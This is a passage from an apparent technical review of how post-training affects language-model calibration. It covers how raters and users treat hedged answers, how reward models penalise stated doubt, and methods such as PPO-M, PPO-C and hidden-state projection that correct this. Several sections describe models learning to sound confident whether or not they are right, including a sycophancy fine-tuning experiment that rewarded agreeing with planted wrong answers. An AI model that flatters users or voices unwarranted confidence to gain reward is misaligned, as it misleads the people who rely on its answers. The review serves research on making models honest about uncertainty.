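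In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023), Zhu, Xu and colleagues measured calibration at each stage. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a base model from Meta, separately on equal-sized samples of two instruction sets, Alpaca and OpenAssistant. Alpaca contains 52,000 examples that a GPT model generated from 175 seed tasks, while the OpenAssistant examples came from volunteers. They tested the models on predicting ordinary text, completing facts from Wikipedia and answering MMLU questions.

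Zhu and colleagues found that instruction tuning generally harmed calibration, and the harm tended to grow with each pass through the data. Tuning on Alpaca did more harm than tuning on OpenAssistant, which they attribute to Alpaca's repetitive examples. On MMLU, one pass through the OpenAssistant data improved calibration, but later passes made it worse. When they applied RLHF to the Alpaca-tuned model, they found no significant further decline, even after three passes.

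They concluded that RLHF has little effect on calibration, but their test was mild. To save computing power, they ran RLHF with LoRA, which trains a small number of extra weights and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. Their instruction-tuning experiments had shown that LoRA limits damage to calibration. The model was also badly calibrated before RLHF, and GPT-4 rather than people ranked the answers used to train the reward model. A longer run that updated all the weights might have had a larger effect.

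*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) attributes miscalibration to reinforcement learning instead. The researchers started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, whose final training stage used GRPO, a method that scores several answers to the same prompt against each other. They trained copies of the model on identical data with supervised fine-tuning, GRPO or DPO. Supervised fine-tuning gave an average ECE of 0.034 and an AUROC of 0.879. Further reinforcement learning made the model more accurate, which narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy without correcting the confidence itself. For instance, a model that is 90% confident and 70% accurate halves its calibration error if its accuracy rises to 80%, even if it is no better at recognising doubtful answers.

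These findings conflict less than the conclusions do. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of penalty as pretraining, so it can teach accurate probabilities for questions like those in its data. *Know When You're Wrong* trained the model on the seven tasks used to test it, including versions in which the model judged its own answers. Zhu and colleagues trained on general instructions and tested on something else. Supervised fine-tuning could well repair calibration in the first setting and damage it in the second. Neither experiment isolates the effect of a full-scale RLHF run on a well-calibrated model, so we don't know how much of GPT-4's decline in calibration came from RLHF.

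### Confidence in an answer under the model's own name

Post-training also worsens calibration in models newer than GPT-4. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared the base and finished versions of six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU. Post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average but tripled the average ECE, from 0.062 to 0.193. Adding the chat template, the markers that divide a conversation into the user's and the assistant's turns, raised it to 0.220. The effect varied widely between models. With the template, ECE rose from 0.057 to 0.109 in the largest Llama model and from 0.062 to 0.421 in the smallest Gemma model. The researchers attribute the change to "instruction tuning", but they compared base models with finished assistants, so their result doesn't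 settle which stage of post-training is responsible.

They also presented each of the four options in turn as the answer and asked the models directly how likely it was to be right. The average ECE of the stated percentages was 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the finished models with the chat template. This counts against Christiano's prediction that the finished models would do about as well as the base models.

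This result is harder to compare with that of Tian and colleagues, whose models stated their confidence in answers they had chosen themselves. Here, the models were shown answers, and three of every four were wrong by design. A model that gave 90% confidence to every answer would have an ECE of 0.65, close to the average for the finished models. Their high ECE may therefore mean that they tend to endorse whatever answer they are shown, and a model that does this could still give sensible confidence figures for its own first choices.

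In the paper's main experiment, the researchers showed a model the same question and answer twice, once with the answer in the user's turn and once in the assistant's. The model's confidence was higher on average when the answer appeared as its own, even though the answer was equally likely to be right in both places. The increase was 18 percentage points when the model stated a percentage, 27 when it gave a verbal rating from "very low" to "very high", and 16 when the researchers measured the probability of the token for "true".

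Greater accuracy can't justify the models' higher confidence in answers presented as their own, because the researchers put every option, right or wrong, in both the user's and the assistant's position. Calibration was also worse in the assistant's position, where the average ECE of stated percentages was 0.18 higher. The effect varied widely between models, with stated percentages rising by 35 points in the larger Qwen model but by less than 2 in the larger Llama model. As a simple remedy, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest presenting a model's answer as the user's when asking the model how likely it is to be right.

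### Paying a model to agree

If ordinary post-training harms calibration, rewarding a model for agreeing with false claims might harm it more. Sahoo (2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*. Each prompt contained a wrong answer, and the model received a reward of 1 for agreeing with it, 0.2 for hedging and −1 for contradicting it, plus up to 0.5 for wording that expressed certainty.

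After 750 training steps, Sahoo compared the model with the original on 1,000 MMLU questions. The ECE had risen only from 0.097 to 0.103, a difference the paper acknowledges was not statistically significant (p = 0.38). A control model fine-tuned on correct trivia answers had an ECE of 0.099. The "collapse" in the paper's title therefore describes where Sahoo thinks such training might lead rather than what happened.

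The training may have been too weak. Before it began, Qwen3-8B corrected the planted error in two of the three sampled answers that Sahoo examined. Sahoo calls the starting point a base model with "raw pretrained weights" but also cites instruction tuning as the reason it resisted the error, so earlier post-training may already have affected its calibration. Or the reward may have changed what the model wrote in conversation while barely changing its probabilities for A, B, C and D. The calibration test could not detect such a change, because in that test the model wrote no sentences and had no user to agree with.

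### Judging honesty after sharpening

The GPT-4 charts are similarly limited because they leave out the model's wording. The rise in ECE is therefore not evidence that the model became less honest, and even a perfect curve would not have shown that it was honest.

Sharpening makes honesty harder to measure. Suppose a base model gives 1712 as the date of the steam engine in 60% of samples, and reward training makes it give that date every time, without hedging. The faithfulness score that Yona and colleagues proposed gives this answer a perfect 1, because all the samples agree. With the base model's 60% as the measure of confidence, the same answer would score 0.6. Training could therefore make a model look more faithful just by making it repeat the same answer.

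Correcting the probabilities with a temperature helps only partly. Researchers choose the temperature that brings confidence closest to accuracy, so the corrected probabilities show how much a user should trust the model's answers. They may not match the model's own confidence, particularly on subjects where the model is consistently wrong. To judge whether a hedge is faithful, researchers need a measure of confidence that reward training has not sharpened, such as the base model's answer probabilities or, if the signal survives training, the finished model's hidden states.

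## How human raters and users treat expressed doubt

OpenAI's researchers suspected that InstructGPT hedged too much because they had told raters to reward humility. Raters without this instruction often prefer answers that don't hedge, and users trust a plain answer about as much as one that claims certainty. Both tendencies favour models that don't express uncertainty. Hedged answers also tend to be worse, so it is hard to tell how much of the raters' preference is bias.

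### How often models expressed doubt in 2023

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested nine GPT, Llama 2 and Claude models between June and November 2023. They gave each model 284 MMLU questions, each with 49 different prompts, for a total of 125,244 queries. One prompt only asked the question, eight asked the model to reason step by step, 24 asked how certain it was, and 16 asked for both. The researchers read through the answers to compile a list of 76 strengtheners and 105 hedges, then searched for them automatically.

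When the prompt only asked the question, 5% of answers contained any wording about certainty. The share rose to 16% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and to 65% when it asked about certainty. (A table in the paper appears to give 0% and 3% for the two lower rates, but its overall average only works out if the rate for step-by-step prompts is 16%.)

Across the prompts that did more than ask the question, 20% of answers contained strengtheners, such as "I'm certain", and 14% contained hedges. Six of the nine models used significantly more strengtheners than hedges. The models were wrong in 47% of the answers with strengtheners and 68% of those with hedges. Their wording therefore carried some information, but a reader who trusted every strengthener would have been misled nearly half the time. The models are now about three years old, so these percentages may not hold for current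 ones.

### From the models' tone back to the raters

To find out where this tone came from, Zhou and colleagues compared three models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family: a base model, one with supervised fine-tuning and one with RLHF. They also compared Llama 2 base models with the chat versions. The base and supervised fine-tuned models produced more hedges than strengtheners, while the RLHF models generally produced more strengtheners. This suggests that RLHF is the source, but the GPT-3 comparison had only one model per stage, and those models may have differed in other ways.

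The researchers then tested a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They gave it questions of the form "What is the capital of X?", each followed only by the opening of an answer, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, strengthened ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

Finally, they examined four datasets used to train that reward model, including OpenAI's comparisons of summaries and Anthropic's comparisons of assistant answers. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the texts that raters chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. Strengtheners were also slightly rarer in the chosen texts, at 2.72% against 2.95%. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than strengthened ones. They chose plain texts 9% more often than strengthened ones.

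The raters liked plain texts best, followed by texts that claimed certainty, and hedged texts least. Training on such choices rewards a model for leaving out any mention of doubt, but gives it little reason to write "I'm certain". This fits the pattern in *Wrong with Confidence*, where most wrong answers had no hedge but very few used assertive wording.

The reward model's penalty for hedging looks far larger than the raters' preference. If its scores represent log odds, as InstructGPT's did, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings corresponds to odds of about 360 to 1 in favor of the plain one. The raters' choices imply odds closer to 1.1 or 1.2 to 1. This may be because the reward model was trained on complete texts, which would make its scores for bare openings unreliable. The order of the three scores is probably more reliable than their size.

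Raters may also prefer strengthened answers because they are more often right, rather than because raters dislike doubt. Suppose a rater always recognises the right answer, ignores tone, and chooses at random when both answers are right or both are wrong. If strengthened answers are right 53% of the time and hedged ones 32%, as in the MMLU test, this rater will choose the strengthened answer about 60% of the time. That is a stronger preference than Zhou and colleagues found in the datasets. The accuracy rates come from different models and tasks, so the calculation shows only that raters can end up choosing against hedges when they judge answers solely on correctness.

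### Raters miss more errors in assertive text

To separate the effect of tone from that of accuracy, researchers need to vary the tone and check the errors independently. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) did this in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* by adding hidden instructions to the prompts of five models, which wrote summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One instruction was to respond in "a cautious, defensive and uncertain way", another was to write authoritatively, assertively and persuasively, and two more varied how complex the language was.

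One group of crowdworkers marked the errors in each text, another rated its quality from 1 to 5, and a third rated how assertive it was. None of them saw the hidden instructions. The researchers carefully checked a subset of the texts themselves to estimate the true error rates.

The crowdworkers reported too few factual errors overall, and they missed more in assertive texts than in cautious ones. They reported more errors in the cautious texts than in texts written without a special instruction, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious ones. The cautious texts tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

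This is better evidence of bias than the counts of chosen and rejected texts, but the experiment changed more than tone. The cautious instruction raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and the researchers had to exclude refusals from the main comparison. They also acknowledge that their error labels were not strictly unbiased.

In a study by Hosking and colleagues, assertiveness correlated with quality ratings at 0.68. They could not tell whether texts were rated higher because they sounded assertive or whether good texts seemed more assertive. In a separate part of the study, factual errors lowered the quality ratings much less than refusals did. Single overall scores may therefore do little to discourage errors, even those a careful check would find.

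A small difference in how often raters miss hedged and confident errors can have a large effect on training. In the earlier reward calculation, a trusting rater who caught half of all wrong answers lowered the threshold for confident wording from 80% to 60%. Suppose the rater still catches half of the hedged wrong answers but only 40% of the confident ones. With the same rewards, the threshold falls to 33%, so the model earns more reward by sounding confident even about some answers that are probably wrong. If the rater catches only 35% of the confident errors, the threshold falls to zero, and the model earns the most reward by always sounding confident.

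Hosking and colleagues also offer preliminary evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive. At the same quality rating, Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than the other models, and Cohere's Command 52B sounded the most humble. Because the models come from different companies, the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training method.

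### Differences between preference datasets

Newer analyses also find a preference for confidence, at least in everyday chat. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) examined 10,000 English conversations from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes between two answers. An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged which answer in each pair showed more of a trait such as confidence or politeness. Each trait's score, from −1 to 1, is the agreement beyond chance between these judgements and the users' votes, multiplied by the share of pairs to which the trait applied.

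Making more confident statements scored 0.10, and acknowledging limitations or uncertainty scored −0.05. The highest score was 0.17, for structured formatting. A score of 0.10 could mean that one answer was more confident in every pair and users chose it 55% of the time, or that confidence differed in only half the pairs and users chose the more confident answer in 60% of those.

The confidence labels are not very reliable, however. Two of the researchers labelled 101 pairs by hand, and among the pairs where both thought the trait applied, they agreed on which answer was more confident only 67% of the time. The results also depended on the AI judge. Gemini rated GPT-5.1-Chat as less confident than GPT-4o (−0.12), but Claude Haiku 4.5 rated it as much more confident (0.44). Gemini's labels for confidence also tended to coincide with its labels for factual correctness, so some of the apparent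 preference for confidence may be a preference for answers that are correct, or that Gemini labels as correct.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) found the traits in the data rather than choosing them in advance. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks data down into a few recognisable features, on the differences between paired answers, and an AI model described each feature in words. The researchers then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, holding length constant. The table lists the features closest to expressed doubt.

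| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 |
| PRISM | Declines to give personal opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Says the answer depends on the user's preferences and circumstances | +1 |

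The Anthropic and Reddit results are consistent with people disliking expressed doubt. PRISM is different because its raters discussed contentious subjects such as abortion and religion. They marked down both answers that took a firm side and answers that took no stance. According to Movva and colleagues, these raters wanted the model to engage with the question in a balanced way.

Findeis and colleagues nevertheless found that PRISM's raters favoured confident answers, much as Chatbot Arena's users did. The two results are compatible if the raters liked balanced answers that were written confidently. Length may also explain part of the difference, because Findeis and colleagues did not hold it constant and Gemini often labelled longer answers as more confident.

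The numbers in the table don't measure how raters treat doubt about facts. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems, because correctness might otherwise dominate the votes. The Anthropic feature also combines admitting uncertainty with dodging the question. Raters could reasonably dislike dodging but still welcome an answer like "I think it was 1712, but I'm not sure." Movva and colleagues warn that a model trained on these votes may come to avoid uncertainty altogether instead of learning to help where it can.

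A dataset can also show raters' preferences only about the ways its answers differ. PRISM contains answers from 21 models, and the answers often differed in whether they engaged with the question. Community Alignment contains sets of four answers that one model wrote to reflect diverse values, so the answers differed more in content than in manner. The near-zero result for "it depends" in that dataset therefore doesn't show that its raters would accept hedges about facts.

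### How users respond to hedges

Unlike raters, who judge answers for pay or cast votes, users have to decide whether to act on an answer. To study this decision, Zhou and colleagues had 25 people in the United States play a trivia game about the capitals of little-known countries. An AI agent called Marvin offered help, but players saw only the opening of its answer, such as "I'm certain it's". They could rely on Marvin or say they would look up the answer later.

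The players relied on Marvin about 90% of the time whether his opening was strengthened or plain. When it was hedged, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. A model that drops its hedges therefore gains almost as much trust as one that claims to be certain, without making a claim of certainty that anyone could object to.

In an interactive version, new groups of 25 people played 50 rounds. They saw Marvin's full answers and learned after each round whether they had made the right decision. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking the answer up earned nothing. In the group where Marvin always expressed certainty in right answers and hedged wrong ones, players made the right decision 97% of the time.

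For another group, Marvin gave five wrong answers with strengtheners during the first 20 rounds, then used his wording correctly for the remaining 30. The players made the right decision in 76% of the early rounds and only 86% of the later ones, so the early errors kept lowering their accuracy. A third group saw Marvin hedge five right answers in the first 20 rounds. Their accuracy started even lower, at 66%, but rose to 98% once his wording became reliable.

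Zhou and colleagues say the players relied too much on the overconfident Marvin, because they trusted 81% of his strengthened answers in the early rounds when only 66% were right. But under the scoring rules, relying on a strengthened answer still earned 0.32 points on average, more than looking it up, so a player who couldn't tell the good answers from the bad would have done best by trusting all of them. The drop in later rounds is clearer evidence of harm, since by then Marvin's wording had become a perfect guide. But each group was small, and the researchers excluded the worst-performing 20% of players to filter out people who weren't trying.

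Real models can't place hedges as accurately as the perfect Marvin, because a model's uncertainty doesn't show exactly which of its answers are wrong. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, compared perfectly placed hedges with hedges based on a model's own uncertainty. They showed 210 people in the United Kingdom recorded exchanges from a puzzle game in which a person described a piece and GPT-4.1 tried to pick it and place it on a board the person could not see. The 210 readers said how they would respond to the model's moves, only 36% of which were right.

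When participants read the model's original messages, they accepted 78% of the wrong moves and 79% of the right ones, so the messages did not help them tell the two apart. Adding a precise description of the chosen piece cut acceptance of wrong moves to 57%. The researchers then added hedges to these descriptions for two more groups.

For one group, the researchers used the correct answers to add hedges to about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. Acceptance of the hedged moves fell from 59% to 34%. Acceptance of right moves fell from 79% to 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

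For the other group, the researchers placed the same hedges wherever GPT-4.1 was most uncertain. They measured uncertainty by asking the model, separately from its move, to divide its confidence among all the available pieces. Of the 42 hedged moves, 29 were wrong and 13 were right. Acceptance of the wrong moves fell from 57% to 41%, which was not statistically significant. Acceptance of the right moves fell from 87% to 49%, but the researchers only describe this drop and did not test it.

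At those rates, 100 hedges would fall on 69 wrong moves and 31 right ones. Users would accept about 11 fewer wrong moves and 12 fewer right ones, so the hedges would do roughly as much harm as good. The model's uncertainty was a poor guide to which moves were wrong in this study. About 64% of all the moves were wrong, so 100 hedges placed at random would have fallen on about 64 wrong moves, nearly as many as the 69 found using the model's uncertainty.

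In both groups, a hedge lowered participants' rating of how confident the model sounded by about 50 points out of 100, whether or not it was well placed. The groups differed in whether the model hedged on the moves that deserved doubt. Participants judged recorded moves and received no feedback, so unlike the trivia players, they had no chance to learn how far to trust the model's hedges.

### When instructions oppose the raters' taste

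Instructions can ask raters to follow their own taste or to set it aside. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced the Community Alignment dataset, told its 3,603 raters to "rely solely on your own opinion and personal preferences". InstructGPT's researchers instead told theirs to reward humility. Rewarding humility encourages hedging, but a rater's preference for plain answers works against this, and the net effect can differ between raters.

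As the InstructGPT calculation showed, reinforcement learning can magnify a slight preference. By the same calculation, if a model starts out hedging 10% of its answers, the best policy would hedge about 20% if raters choose the hedged version 52% of the time, and about 5% if they choose it 48% of the time. A slight change in the raters' instructions could therefore turn a model that hedges too much into one that rarely hedges. If the pressures for and against hedging cancelled exactly, the model would hedge as often as before, and its hedges would match its actual uncertainty no better.

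More detailed instructions may not be enough either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) says that raters who share the same values can still disagree about what "honest" means, and that under time pressure they may judge by superficial features. It also warns that forcing unsure raters to choose can produce judgements that reflect no real preference, and recommends letting them answer "unsure" without a penalty. This would at least keep some guesses about tone out of the data, particularly on questions where raters can't check the facts.

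Developers can also change votes after users cast them. Movva and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena's users often preferred a harmful answer to a refusal. Reversing up to 1,000 of these votes before training a reward model raised its accuracy on a safety test from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no measurable loss in other areas. Zhou and colleagues suggest swapping labels to reduce overconfidence, but warn that this could introduce new biases.

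Reversing every rater vote against a hedge would reward needless doubt along with justified doubt, because the text alone doesn't show whether a hedge matches the model's confidence. GPT-4's rule-based reward models would have the same problem.

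## How reward models score stated confidence

In RLHF, raters' choices reach the language model only through the reward model, so a bias about tone can affect the language model only if it shows up in the reward model's scores. The test by Zhou and colleagues suggested that reward models penalize hedges heavily, but it used only the openings of answers. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored complete answers and varied only a confidence rating at the end. It also trained language models to see whether the bias carried over, and tried two ways of removing it.

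### The same answer with a higher rating

Leng and colleagues used RewardBench, a set of about 3,000 prompts, each with a better (chosen) answer and a worse (rejected) one. To each prompt they added an instruction asking for a confidence rating from 0 to 10 after the answer. They then appended ratings such as "Confidence: 8" to the answers, drawing high ones at random from 7 to 10 and low ones from 0 to 3. The ratings were therefore unrelated to the quality of the answers.

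The table's percentages are calculated from the paper's counts. ArmoRM and the Llama 3 model are ordinary reward models. Tulu 2 is a language model trained with DPO, and its implied reward for an answer depends on how much more likely DPO made that answer.

| Comparison | ArmoRM | Llama 3 reward model | Tulu 2 (DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ratings: chosen answer beats rejected answer | 92% | 83% | 75% |
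| Chosen answer: high rating beats low rating | 97% | 97% | 60% |
| Rejected answer: high rating beats low rating | 87% | 94% | 59% |
| Chosen answer with low rating beats rejected answer with high rating | 41% | 48% | 64% |

These models scored the high confidence rating above the low one on both good and bad answers. A good reward model would prefer the high rating only on good answers and the low rating on bad ones. Adding a random rating removed most of the ability of ArmoRM and the Llama 3 model to tell the better answer from the worse one. Some rejected answers are correct but less helpful, so high confidence in them isn't always misplaced. That doesn't explain why low ratings reduced the scores of chosen answers so much.

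The bias depends heavily on the instruction. When Leng and colleagues removed it and left only the rating, ArmoRM gave the high rating a higher score on just 53% of rejected answers, and low-rated chosen answers outscored high-rated rejected ones 89% of the time. The Llama 3 reward model still gave the high rating a higher score on 87% of rejected answers. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain in ordinary conversation, where few users ask for a number.

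### Stated confidence after PPO and DPO

Leng and colleagues first compared four public models on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Two had only supervised fine-tuning. The other two were versions trained further, one with DPO and one with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common algorithm for the last step of RLHF. The fine-tuned models gave a wide range of confidence ratings, while the preference-trained versions gave mostly high ones.

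They then ran PPO themselves, starting from fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. In the standard run, no training prompt included a request for a confidence rating. In a second run, a quarter of the single-turn prompts did, so the reward model could score the ratings directly. The table gives results for Llama 3 when it reasoned before answering, on CommonsenseQA and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

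| Training | GSM8K: ECE | AUROC | Accuracy | CommonsenseQA: ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.437 | 0.514 | 54.8% | 0.193 | 0.616 | 71.0% |
| Standard PPO | 0.257 | 0.523 | 73.9% | 0.177 | 0.629 | 73.6% |
| PPO with rating prompts | 0.255 | 0.504 | 74.3% | 0.265 | 0.562 | 71.9% |

The paper's claim that standard PPO made calibration worse than fine-tuning alone isn't supported by its results for Llama 3. Across six datasets, with and without reasoning, Llama 3's expected calibration error (ECE) fell in nine of 12 comparisons. Mistral's rose in eight of 12, though never by more than 0.02. When Mistral was compared before and after DPO, its ECE rose in six cases and fell in six.

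On GSM8K, Llama 3's ECE fell because its accuracy rose by 19 points. Its average confidence also rose, from an estimated 98.5% or so before PPO to about 99.6% after it. These estimates add ECE and accuracy, since ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy if a model is overconfident at every level.

The run with rating prompts is a better test of the reward model's bias, because the standard run had no ratings to reward. For Llama 3, adding these prompts raised ECE above that of standard PPO in nine of 12 comparisons. On an object-counting task, the model's accuracy was 50.3%, its ECE 0.497 and its AUROC 0.5, as expected if it rated its confidence 10 every time. For Mistral, ECE rose in six comparisons and fell in six. The difference may be because Mistral was trained with a fifth of the learning rate and five times the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

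### Two changes to the reward

The first repair, PPO-M, retrains the reward model. Leng and colleagues took pairs of chosen and rejected answers and made two copies of each answer, one with a high rating and one with a low rating. They then trained the reward model to minimise

−ln σ(R(chosen, high) − R(chosen, low)) − ln σ(R(rejected, low) − R(rejected, high)),

averaged over the pairs. R is the reward model's score, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns a difference in scores into a probability. Suppose a rejected answer scores 2 points higher with a high rating than with a low one. The second term is then −ln σ(−2), or about 2.13. If retraining reverses the gap, so that the low rating scores 2 points higher, the term falls to 0.13.

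This needs no new labels, but the existing ones must reflect a real difference in quality. In some maths data, for instance, the chosen and rejected answers reach the same solution by different routes, so training the reward model to favour doubt about the rejected answer would mislead it. Leng and colleagues therefore kept only pairs with a large difference in quality scores, and sampled at random from datasets without scores.

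Retraining only partly corrected the bias. The Llama 3 reward model now scored the low confidence rating above the high one on 62% of rejected answers, up from 6%. But it favoured the high rating on only 64% of chosen answers, down from 97%. When neither answer had a rating, its accuracy at picking the chosen one barely changed, at 82%.

The second repair, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and changes how the training uses its scores. It removes the rating from the answer, scores what remains, and computes

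reward = r + w × (r − m) × (s − 0.5).

Here r is the score of the answer without its rating, s is the rating divided by 10, w is a constant that Leng and colleagues set to 2, and m is a running average of scores. Each new batch moves m a tenth of the way towards that batch's average. If an answer has no rating, s is 0.5 and the reward is r.

Suppose m is 1. An answer that scores 1.5 is better than average, and with a rating of 9 its reward is 1.5 + 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.9. The table gives the reward for other ratings and for an answer that scores below average.

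| Score without rating | Rating of 9 | Rating of 5 | Rating of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 0.4 | −0.08 | 0.4 | 0.76 |

High confidence now raises the reward only for answers that score above average. But the formula gives no incentive to state intermediate confidence, because the reward is linear in s. The best rating is 10 if the answer's expected score is above m and 0 if it is below. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of scoring 1.5 and a 40% chance of scoring 0.4. Its expected score is 1.06, just above the average, so the best rating is 10.

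With w set to 2, a rating of 0 also protects the model from losing reward for a bad answer, because the reward equals m regardless of the answer's quality. "I don't know" similarly earns a fixed reward in the abstention schemes. PPO-M doesn't directly reward intermediate ratings either, since its training pairs contain only high and low ones.

### Results of the repairs

The paper's main example is Llama 3 on GSM8K, where PPO-M had an ECE 6.44 points (hundredths) lower and accuracy 2.73 points higher than the rating-prompt run. Leng and colleagues present these figures as improvements over standard PPO, but the differences from standard PPO are 6.57 and 3.11 points.

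Of the 6.44 points, 2.73 came from higher accuracy and, by the same estimate as before, about 3.7 from lower ratings. The average rating fell from 99.8% to about 96%, while the model was right 77% of the time. PPO-C lowered ECE further, to 0.155, with an average rating of about 92%. The AUROCs were 0.550 for PPO-M and 0.558 for PPO-C, so the ratings still barely helped a user tell right answers from wrong ones.

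The other datasets show a similar pattern. Compared with standard PPO, PPO-M lowered ECE in 23 of 24 comparisons and PPO-C in all 24, but PPO-M raised AUROC in only 13 and PPO-C in 16. The repairs thus lowered the general level of confidence much more reliably than they made confidence informative. Neither did much harm to Llama 3's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, which was 8.00 with standard PPO, 8.05 with PPO-M and 7.87 with PPO-C.

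A version of PPO-M for DPO better separated right answers from wrong ones. Leng and colleagues added the two rating terms to the usual DPO objective and continued training a Mistral model that had already been through DPO. On GSM8K with reasoning, its AUROC rose from 0.525 to 0.718 and its ECE fell from 0.418 to 0.189. A control model trained on the same pairs without ratings had an AUROC of 0.595 and an ECE of 0.346. AUROC rose in all 12 comparisons with the original DPO model. Training on labels of better and worse answers can therefore make a model's ratings more informative, perhaps most easily when the model trains on the ratings directly instead of through a reward model that often scores them wrongly.

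### Confidence in the reward model's judgement

PPO-M ties high confidence ratings to chosen answers, and PPO-C ties them to high reward scores. Neither method checks which answer the language model itself favours. The meaning of the ratings is even less clear because the instruction is to state confidence in the answer's "accuracy or helpfulness".

Suppose a model gives 1712 as the date of Newcomen's engine in half of its samples and other dates in the rest. A faithful confidence rating would be about 5 out of 10. If the model writes a fluent paragraph giving the date as 1698, and that paragraph scores above average, PPO-C rewards it for a rating of 10. Another model correctly gives 1712 every time, but as a bare date, which scores below average because the reward model gives fuller answers higher scores. PPO-C rewards this model for a rating of 0.

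PPO-C also compares scores between prompts. Reward models are usually trained only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, which gives no reason to trust such comparisons. If every answer to one prompt scored 5 points higher, the training loss would be the same, but PPO-C would treat all those answers as far above average and reward high confidence in them. In practice, scores may be more comparable across prompts than this example implies, and the lower ECEs suggest that they carry some information about correctness.

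The reward model's judgement could stand in for the language model's confidence if both models contained the same knowledge. For Llama 3, their knowledge may overlap because both started from the same fine-tuned model. But the paper doesn't compare the ratings with the language model's intrinsic confidence, so it is unknown whether the ratings became more faithful.

### Hedges in words, in 2026

People rarely give numerical confidence ratings in conversation, so it matters whether reward models treat ordinary hedges the same way. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested this on five reward models, most of them close to the best available. They compared plain answers ("The answer is X") with hedged ones ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X") on questions from GSM8K, MMLU, BigBench and PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with plausible wrong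 answers.

They argue that a reward model capable of the task should rank a plain right answer first, then a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and finally a plain wrong answer. But in 19 of the 20 combinations of reward model and dataset, the plain wrong answer usually scored higher than the hedged wrong one. Hedging a right answer also made it more likely to lose to a plain wrong one. Skywork-Llama-8B, the best-performing model on a public leaderboard, scored the hedged right answer above the plain wrong one only 26.5% of the time on GSM8K.

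The paper reports that accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the right answer contained a hedge, and its results by model show that this means percentage points. The drop was 9.4 points for DeBERTa, an older and weaker reward model, and between 22.6 and 30.6 points for the others. Newer reward models therefore still show the bias, though the test used short answers with known solutions and a stock hedge that gives no reason for the doubt.

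### Removing a direction for hedging

Fein and colleagues corrected the reward models without retraining them. They took the hidden state from which a reward model computes its score and averaged it over hedged answers, then over plain ones. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction p that represents hedging. For any new answer with hidden state h, they replaced h with

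h − α (p · h) p.

The term p · h measures how far h points in the hedging direction. With α = 1, the formula removes that component entirely. For example, if p were the first coordinate axis, the formula would set the first coordinate to zero and leave the others unchanged. The reward model then computes its score from the resulting vector.

After this change, the effect of hedging a right answer ranged from a 1.8-point drop in accuracy to a 3.6-point gain. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the test that Leng and colleagues used, stayed at 70.1%.

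The correction also made the models' scoring of hedges depend more on whether they had got the question right. Fein and colleagues split the questions by whether the reward model had scored the right answer highest when no answer contained a hedge, then compared its scores for the plain and hedged versions of the right answer. On MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B originally scored the plain version higher on 99.7% of the questions it got right and 98.6% of those it got wrong. After the correction, the figures were 65.4% and 33.7%. In all 20 combinations, the corrected models favoured the plain version on questions they had got right, and in 18 they favoured the hedged version on questions they had got wrong.

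So the corrected preference partly follows the reward model's own assessment of the answer. But the split is only between right and wrong picks, which is a crude measure of uncertainty, and rates such as 65.4% leave many exceptions. The assessment is also the reward model's, so a language model trained on these scores could learn to hedge where the reward model would be uncertain, even if the language model's own answers never varied.

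Removing the direction completely can discard useful information. In a separate test, Fein and colleagues attached ratings of low, medium or high confidence to right answers and checked whether the reward model favoured higher ratings on questions it could answer. Setting α to 1 raised the correlation between the two from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. An α of 0.5 left the Llama model's correlation almost unchanged. Developers would therefore have to tune the strength of the correction for each reward model. Fein and colleagues didn't train a language model on the corrected scores, so the correction's effect on how models word their answers is unknown.

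### Language models as judges

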